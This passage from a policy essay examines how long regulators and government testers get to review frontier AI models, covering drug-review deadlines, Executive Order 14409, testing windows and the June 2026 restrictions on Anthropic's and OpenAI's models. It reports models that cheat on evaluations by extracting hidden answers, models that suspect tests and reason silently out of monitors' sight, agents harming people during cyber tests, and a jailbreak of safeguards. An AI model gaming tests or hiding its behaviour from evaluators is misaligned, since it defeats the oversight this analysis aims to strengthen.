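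In the American and European safety data, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The difference was larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December. Cohen and colleagues checked whether these drugs were more novel, or whether companies had timed their applications to reach a busy reviewer, and found no sign of either. Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure of safety, since popular drugs attract more of them, but the American result remained after the researchers adjusted for how widely patients used each drug.

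An AI regulator without a deadline could therefore still rush before Christmas or a budget hearing.

### Drug reviews in one to two months

In June 2025, the FDA began an experiment with much shorter reviews, promising selected companies a decision in one to two months through "national priority vouchers". The programme had awarded 18 vouchers by January 2026, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026), and the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists nine approvals by 17 July.

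The FDA saves time by accepting parts of an application early and holding a one-day meeting of its specialists. The short review period starts when the complete application is submitted, so it leaves out some of the work. Staff may also extend a review, so the promised period is not fixed. The FDA says that voucher drugs must meet its usual standards and that the normal review centres still make the decisions.

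Critics doubt that this is possible. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School told Newsday that such short reviews lacked "scientific precedent" and that the FDA did not have the resources to do them in the usual detail. PBS reported that some staff working on an anti-obesity pill had heard that they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. But Newsday also cited a Reuters report that officials had delayed two voucher reviews, partly over safety concerns, including a patient's death. If so, the target did not stop reviewers from taking more time when they saw a problem.

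It is too early to say whether voucher drugs are less safe. The FDA approved the first one only in December 2025, and in the study by Downing and colleagues, the first safety event typically came 4.2 years after approval. Even the claims about speed are uncertain. When the agency asked for public comments on the programme, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* noted questions about whether the commissioner had described the review times accurately.

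The vouchers show that a faster review can become a favour. The FDA chooses which products qualify, and its criteria include affordability and moving production to the United States, neither of which makes a drug easier to review. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, describes concerns among experts, companies and FDA staff about political interference. In a letter on the website of CSPI (2026), a consumer group, the signatories objected to the politicised selection as well as the short timeline. If officials could choose which AI developers got a one-month review and which waited six, the deadline would no longer protect companies from favouritism.

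### How far AI resembles a drug

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend, at least in part, on the results. They argue that a simple copy of this system would be a poor fit for frontier AI, because a regulator would struggle to define the product and estimate the probability of its harms. Those harms might also spread beyond the user, and responsibility for a model is often divided among several organisations. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, but they want governments to learn from other kinds of AI rules and to improve testing.

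*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable, calling for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation for frontier AI. It recommends several measures that governments should take before applying such regulation. Both works treat better preparation as essential, so they disagree less than their titles suggest.

The FDA's ten-month drug reviews involve different work from what an AI review would probably require. By the time a company applies to sell a drug, it has usually spent five to ten years testing it on people, and its application can run to 100,000 pages. FDA staff mainly check this existing evidence, whereas an AI reviewer would probably have to produce much of the evidence itself before the deadline. A law could reduce this burden by requiring developers to complete specified tests before they apply, but the reviewer would still need time to repeat some of them and look for dangers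 the developer had missed.

### A simple model of review length

A little mathematics shows what the best length depends on. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real system. The expected loss from a review of *T* days is:

L(T) = cT + pH·exp(−λT)

Here *c* is the loss from each day's delay, such as missed sales or users going without a helpful product. The probability that the model has a serious hidden danger is *p*, and *H* is the harm if the developer releases it with that danger in place, so *pH* is the expected harm from releasing the model untested. The rate at which testers find dangers is λ (lambda). The term exp(−λT) shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the days pass, because testers become less likely to have missed the danger.

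Each extra day costs *c* and removes a little of the remaining risk. The early days remove the most. The review should stop when another day would cost as much as the risk it removes, which gives the best length, T*:

T* = ln(λpH/c)/λ

Suppose a day's delay costs 1 unit and releasing the model untested would cause an expected harm of 100 units. The results for three speeds of testing are:

| Speed of testing (λ) | Chance of finding a remaining danger each day | Best review length | Expected harm left at release | Total expected loss |
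|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 35 days | 50 | 85 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23 days | 10 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 8 days | 2 | 10 |

Better testing can justify a shorter review because testers reach diminishing returns sooner. The eight-day review in the last row is also much safer than the 35-day review in the first. With slow testing, even the best deadline cuts the total loss by only 15%, from 100 to 85, so Congress would reduce the loss far more by paying for better testers than by adjusting the deadline.

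Better testing can also lengthen the best review. At a testing speed of λ = 0.01, testers learn so little that even one day's delay isn't worthwhile, so the best length is zero. Doubling the speed to 0.02 makes a 35-day review worthwhile. The best length peaks at about 37 days and then falls as testing improves further.

In the model, giving AI systems with different risks the same review time also increases expected loss. At λ = 0.1, the best review length rises from 23 days to 46 for a system with ten times the expected harm. If the law forced the reviewer to stop after 23 days, the expected loss would be 123 units instead of 56. For a system with a tenth of the original expected harm, the best review length is zero, and a compulsory 23-day wait would raise the expected loss from 10 units to 24.

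The real problem is harder, mainly because nobody knows λ. Testers usually find the obvious dangers first, so their progress slows, and more time will not reveal a danger that their methods cannot detect. The formula also assumes that the developer releases the model when the review ends. In the first row of the table, half the expected harm remains when further testing stops being worthwhile. A reviewer in that position might do better to refuse approval than to ask for another month.

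### When time runs out

Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. The rule for what happens when the deadline passes determines who bears that penalty and which result an official can get by doing nothing.

If a developer may release its model when the deadline passes without a decision, a late reviewer loses its say, so it has a strong reason to finish on time. But it can do that by refusing approval. Carpenter and colleagues note that when the FDA rejects a drug just before the deadline, it often simply returns the work to the company, with much less risk to its own reputation than if it had approved the drug. An AI reviewer facing automatic release might therefore issue hasty refusals instead of hasty approvals. A timid reviewer might let the deadline pass on a controversial model so that nobody had to sign the approval.

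The developer, meanwhile, would gain from a slow review. It could answer questions late, send testers more documents than they could read in time, or apply when they were busiest. Tolling the deadline while information is missing would discourage late answers but do less about the other two tactics. A government that disliked regulation could also defeat the system without repealing it, by understaffing the reviewer and letting models through as their deadlines passed.

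If a model stays barred from release when the reviewer misses the deadline, the developer has every reason to submit a complete application and answer questions quickly. The reviewer has less reason to hurry, since it can still block release after the deadline. An official who wanted to punish a company could do so by never deciding. The company would have no refusal to challenge, and although it could ask a court to order a decision, the model might be commercially obsolete before the court ruled.

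A duty to report missed deadlines gives the reviewer a milder reason to finish than automatic release does, and it leaves the developer's position unchanged. The drug evidence suggests that such a duty can still matter. No law requires the FDA to meet its review dates, and a drug never goes on sale just because the agency is late. Approvals still clustered before the deadline, because the agency's reputation and part of its funding depended on meeting its targets. Congress can therefore put real pressure on a reviewer without automatic release, and an automatic release rule could make the rush worse.

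The FDA's experience also shows a flaw in penalties that apply only once. A late drug no longer counts towards the agency's annual target, so staff have less reason to hurry it, and the approval rate drops sharply after the deadline. A better rule for AI would keep pressure on the reviewer after the deadline, for example by requiring it to explain every week which tests remain, why they matter and when it expects to finish.

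The choice between the other two rules should depend on how much harm a mistaken release could do. In the model above, with λ = 0.1 and an expected harm of 100, the total loss is about the same for releasing after seven days (57 units) as for waiting 60 days (60 units). If the expected harm is 1,000, the loss is 504 units for releasing after seven days and only 62 for waiting 60 days. For models that could cause severe harm, release should therefore remain prohibited if the reviewer hasn't decided by the deadline, with repeated reports to discourage delay. The law should also set a final date by which the reviewer must approve or refuse with reasons, so that the developer has a decision to challenge.

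Even with these rules, some approvals would come at the last minute. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank" where drugs approved in busy periods would get one more check before going on sale. A similar rule for AI could limit a model approved on the final day to a small group of users for two weeks while testers rechecked anything they had rushed. This would slightly delay full release, but it would give reviewers a middle option between blocking a model and letting everyone use it at once.

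## How long do government testers get with a new model?

Government testers have usually had about a week with a new model before its release, in the few cases where a developer published the figure. Under Executive Order 14409, American testers can get up to 30 days if the developer agrees. More time allows better tests, but some models can now detect that they may be under test, and extra days alone will not show how they behave when they detect no sign of testing.

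### What Executive Order 14409 offers

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days from 2 June to set up a way of testing models with advanced hacking abilities. They had to develop classified benchmarks for those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

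The departments also had to design a voluntary framework, which remains unpublished. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure. For example, a power company might use the model to find flaws in its own software before criminals do.

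The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. News reports often missed this. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, for instance, described a review 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March, to partners on 31 March and to the public on 30 April. The government would have 30 days with the model before partners got it and, if the developer let it keep its access, 60 days before the public did.

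Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers five days still complies with the order. Because testing is voluntary, the order has no rule for what happens when the testing period ends. The order bars mandatory licensing, but the administration still restricted Anthropic's models by other means that same month. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a test overran.

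The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside the 30-day offer. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements with developers.

According to The Next Web, an earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review and formal government authority to evaluate frontier models. Press accounts of the drafts give review periods ranging from 14 to 90 days. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May, saying the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". AI companies had argued that compulsory testing would slow them down and help their Chinese competitors. They gained more from the change to voluntary testing than from the cut to 30 days, since a company can decline a voluntary test of any length.

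### The time testers have had

CAISI's agreements have no published testing window. NIST gave no number of days when it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements allow CAISI to test models in classified environments and to continue testing after release. Testing after release helps when time runs short, but any danger found then has already reached users.

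The best figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the research, and miclchen checked only some of it. The list leaves out every model whose testing time nobody published, so it may not be typical of the industry.

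CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and one week with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave UK AISI an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before launch, and called this "fairly short notice". These figures all concern Anthropic's models, so they do not show whether OpenAI or Google gave the two governments more time. They also predate Trump's order.

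Independent testers have sometimes had longer. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, spent three weeks testing GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and had access four weeks before release. This was the longest recent window that miclchen found. METR had ten business days with each of two models that Anthropic released in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). It did not give the number of days in two June reports, on Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

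In 2025, press reports described shortened safety testing at OpenAI, and the dates that miclchen collected partly support them. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. Outside testers started on versions of GPT-4o about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024. In early 2025, METR had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5. These periods are not directly comparable, because the first counts from recruitment, the second covers a large group working on several versions, and the third is one organisation's access to one version. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 later that year, which suggests that testing times did not simply keep shrinking.

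The table gives the main windows since September 2025. A dash means that neither miclchen nor the tester's own report gives the detail.

| Model | Tester | Time | Depth of access | Limits the tester reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Under a week | Early version | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attempts to break the model's safeguards | – | – |
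| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | Too little time to develop the experiments it needed, so it gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | METR | – | Remote access | Could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities |
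| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | – | Final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | No robust measurement of how long a task the model could complete |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | Remote access with visible reasoning | Ran only a small number of tests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | Remote access | Did not assess alignment or check compliance with Anthropic's safety thresholds |

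Even these figures can overstate testing time, because access may begin days before the tester can start work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. The model launched on 5 February, but Apollo indicated that it had less time to test than the period between those dates.

Developers can give testers more time by sharing a model earlier. For example, METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published them in November. But testers may then examine a version that differs from the one the public gets. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes a substantial gap in ability between the early Mythos Preview that UK AISI first reviewed and the final version.

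### Which tests fit in a week

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems. Testers can run public benchmarks, try known ways of getting round safeguards and reuse software from earlier tests. They usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat tests that went wrong.

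Charnock and colleagues contrast this with the 20 business days, or about four weeks, that the European Union's code of practice treats as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The maximum in Trump's order is therefore close to the European minimum. Four weeks is enough time for testers to build tests for a particular model and repeat them often enough to get reliable results. The comparison assumes the number of testers stays the same. A larger team could do more in a week, though it could not speed up every step.

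Automated tests are the easiest to fit into a few days because testers can run many copies of a model at once, but quick tests do not always produce a useful answer. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It would have needed more hard tasks to find one from testing alone. Testers can write such tasks before they receive a model, so a government could get more from a short window by paying for this work in advance.

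Testers discover some problems only after they run the tests. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, so METR did not treat any of these figures as robust. To get a better estimate, testers would have to work out how the model cheated, repair the tasks and run them again, which they could not do under a deadline that allows time for only one round of tests.

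Testers can also save time by relying on the developer's own evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR based its assessment mainly on this information and supplemented it with its own tests. A reviewer that worked this way would need some way to check what the company told it.

Studies with human participants take much longer. To find out whether a model would help a novice make a dangerous virus, for example, researchers might give one group the model and another group only the internet, and compare how well they do on a harmless laboratory task. They first have to recruit participants, get ethical approval and arrange laboratory space. The participants then need time to learn and do the work, and experts have to mark the results.

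Such a study also needs many people. Suppose 10% of novices can complete the task with the internet alone, and researchers want to know whether the model raises this to 25%. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, they need about 100 people in each group. These numbers are only illustrative, but testers who needed groups that large could not start from nothing and finish in a week. If they had recruited everyone in advance, they might fit a one-day task into a 30-day window, but not a laboratory project that takes participants two months.

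What testers can do in the time they have also depends on their level of access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where testers can only question the model and read its output, from grey-box access, where they can also see some of its internal workings or train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and change the internal workings fully. Further training can reveal dangerous abilities that ordinary questions miss, but testers with only black-box access cannot do this, however long they have. A law that promised 30 days without specifying the kind of access would let the developer decide how much testers could do in that time.

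The testers must also be able to work during the window. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. It reported the incident in August 2026 and resumed most testing around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In the meantime, it tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. A 30-day review that began during the pause could have ended before AISI could run the most important cyber tests. A law would need to provide for such interruptions, either by pausing the clock or by sending the model to another qualified tester.

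### When the model suspects a test

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says the findings came from testing models before release. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, that evaluators were reading that text.

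A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, but Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 gives some evidence that this suspicion affects behaviour. The company examined the model's internal workings and scored each transcript for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the score was high in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is a serious gap because, if suspicion makes a model more careful, its test results will look better than its behaviour in ordinary use.

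More testing might not help much if the model often suspects that it is being tested. If testers see no misbehaviour in 1,000 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such runs. But suppose the model suspects a test in 960 of them, and testers can learn nothing from those runs about how it acts when it doesn't. With only 40 useful runs left, they can't rule out a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7% when the model doesn't suspect a test. They would need 25,000 runs to get back to 0.3%. If the model suspected a test every time, no number of runs would be enough.

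This is the worst case, because some runs in which a model suspects a test probably do reveal something about its normal behaviour. But it also assumes that testers can tell when a model suspects a test, which is becoming harder. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the hardest problems earlier models solved this way would take about six. A model that can do more reasoning silently can also suspect a test without writing that down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind the institute's findings, that some of the changes were happening faster than they had expected.

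Testers could use extra time to make their tests more realistic, giving a model fewer reasons to suspect it is being tested, but they would probably learn more from deeper access. They could look for signs of suspicion inside the model, as Anthropic did, or study records of how the developer's own staff had used it. METR reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour, but warned that later models might learn to hide theirs. METR said that checking for this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional testing before release does not provide.

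### American testers first

In September 2026, the White House interfered with how long British testers got with new models. The first sign came at the start of the month, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without giving it to UK AISI. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out the same week.

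On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official had confirmed it. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy with "every new frontier model". UK AISI's early test of Astra is consistent with that claim only if American testers had already finished testing the model.

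The concern about security has some merit, since a model that finds software flaws could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But access for a friendly government's testers is much narrower than a release, and the request could make testing take longer. If the Americans took 30 days and the British then took eight, a developer would wait 38 days for both results, instead of 30 if they worked at the same time. A developer that launched as soon as the American test was over would leave the British no time to test before release. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get access to test the companies' new models.

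*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. UK AISI's December findings included tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so it had regained early access to at least one of Anthropic's models. That access still depends on the developer's consent, and the White House interrupted it with only a request.

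## What happened when the US government held models back in June 2026?

The Trump administration restricted public access to new AI models in June 2026, three months before the White House interfered with British testing. On 12 June it imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of another at the administration's request. Both companies returned to general release within three weeks of being restricted, but neither had a published standard to meet, and no court ruled on whether the controls were legal.

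### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners that used it for cyber defence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers from the company, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

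On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

Accounts of those hours differ. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that officials described the controls as a last resort. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

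At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

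### A disputed flaw

Lutnick cited legal powers in the letter but did not explain the danger. Anthropic learned about the suspected jailbreak from conversations with officials. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Sacks described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic disagreed. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the code. Katie Moussouris, who heads the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what defenders would normally ask.

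These findings weaken the case for an emergency ban, because withdrawing Fable would not have kept these abilities from attackers. They don't show that Fable was safe in general, and most of the comparisons come from the company that wanted the ban lifted.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggested another motive, though it was unclear which organisation had gained access to Mythos or how. If Chinese access was the main worry, better safeguards on Fable would not have resolved it.

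### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this even of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why Fable had to stay offline until Anthropic improved them. CAISI has stopped publishing its test reports, so outsiders cannot check what it found.

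On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and that suitable safeguards were in place. But he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable stayed offline for a few more days, although its safeguards were stronger.

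The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It continued to negotiate with officials over which other partners could use Mythos.

### OpenAI's limited release

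OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model only to approved partners at first. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model.

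On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to about 20 customers. The Information reported that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it accepted this process as the quickest route to a wider release but objected to it becoming the "long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems.

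CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve. He also confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. Such a stake would give the government a financial interest in a developer whose models it reviews.

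OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had given the company a "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. The official's statement was formally true, since OpenAI had received only a request. But the government had shut down the models of OpenAI's main rival two weeks before OpenAI's own limited launch, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm the company.

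### Export law as a way to stop a release

Export controls normally restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department can also privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but had never used one so broadly.

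Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries, such as China and Russia. That rule is a poor fit for a ban that also covered civilians from countries such as Britain and Canada.

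It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers but never gets the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The department had published three advisory opinions since 2009 treating remote use of software as outside export controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

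The government could reply that foreigners can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with reverse-engineering a finished program to recover its source code. That is also possible, but the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) offered the government a better argument, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. He considered the legal authority plausible. However, this argument would support a ban on all foreign access only if the safeguards were too weak to block such answers, which was the point in dispute.

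Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the legal questions remain open.

Even if the directive was lawful, export control is an awkward substitute for approval. It worked as a complete ban only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. A developer that verified every user's nationality could have kept selling the model to Americans, including criminals, under the same directive.

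The directive came ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promised voluntary testing. The directive is easier to reconcile with the order legally than politically. The order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing covers only its own provisions on frontier models. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Lutnick claimed to be using one of those. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that developers now knew about the "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route. Given that threat, a developer may not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

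### The missing parts of a review

The two cases had few of the features of an ordinary review:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Licence requirement, with penalties | Request |
| Trigger | Reported jailbreak, after release | "Mythos-like" capability, before release |
| Published standard | None | None |
| Time limit | None; controls lasted 18 days | None; limited release lasted 13 days |
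| Written reasons | Legal provisions, but no facts | None published |
| Appeal | A customer sued but dropped the case | No formal decision to challenge |

The closest thing to a standard came from an administration official, who told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government. Developers could tell from this roughly which models officials wanted to see, but not how strong the safeguards had to be. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no company could release a new one, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect.

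Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale to rate the severity of jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to discover. If Anthropic's test results are right, Amazon's finding would score low on how much it adds to existing tools. A regulator could use a scale like this, but it would need to set the threshold for action itself, because the companies drafting the scale would also be affected by the results.

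Neither restriction had an expiry date, so the models could have stayed restricted indefinitely if officials had done nothing. The 18 and 13 days are poor guides to how long a proper review needs. Part of Anthropic's time went to negotiating and building the new classifier, and OpenAI's discussions with the government had begun well before its limited launch.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the directive in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide. An approval law would normally specify the criteria and the decision-maker before a case arose.

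The decision also faced little outside scrutiny. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the directive and did not need to. By contrast, an ordinary export licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler insisted that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". But Lutnick's letter arrived less than a day after Amazon's call, so any evaluation of the jailbreak itself must have been brief.

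### Recalling a model and delaying one

Withdrawing Fable cut off customers within hours, interrupting work they were already doing with it. Some may have been using the model to repair the kind of vulnerabilities that worried the government. Delaying GPT-5.6 caused less disruption because OpenAI's customers did not yet depend on it, although they still had to wait for a better product.

A recall can use evidence that did not exist before launch. Government testers had already examined Fable's safeguards, but Amazon found a new way round them within days of the release. The government could not act on such a discovery if the law let it block models only before release. A recall can also be quick and nearly complete when the model runs on the developer's servers, as Anthropic showed. It would do little to limit access to a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

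Recall and pre-release review therefore need different time limits. A reviewer can reasonably delay an unreleased model for a few weeks under a known deadline. An emergency recall may have to begin within hours, before anyone has finished investigating. That haste makes it more important that the government give its reasons promptly and that the order lapse unless officials confirm it.

### Was the action justified?

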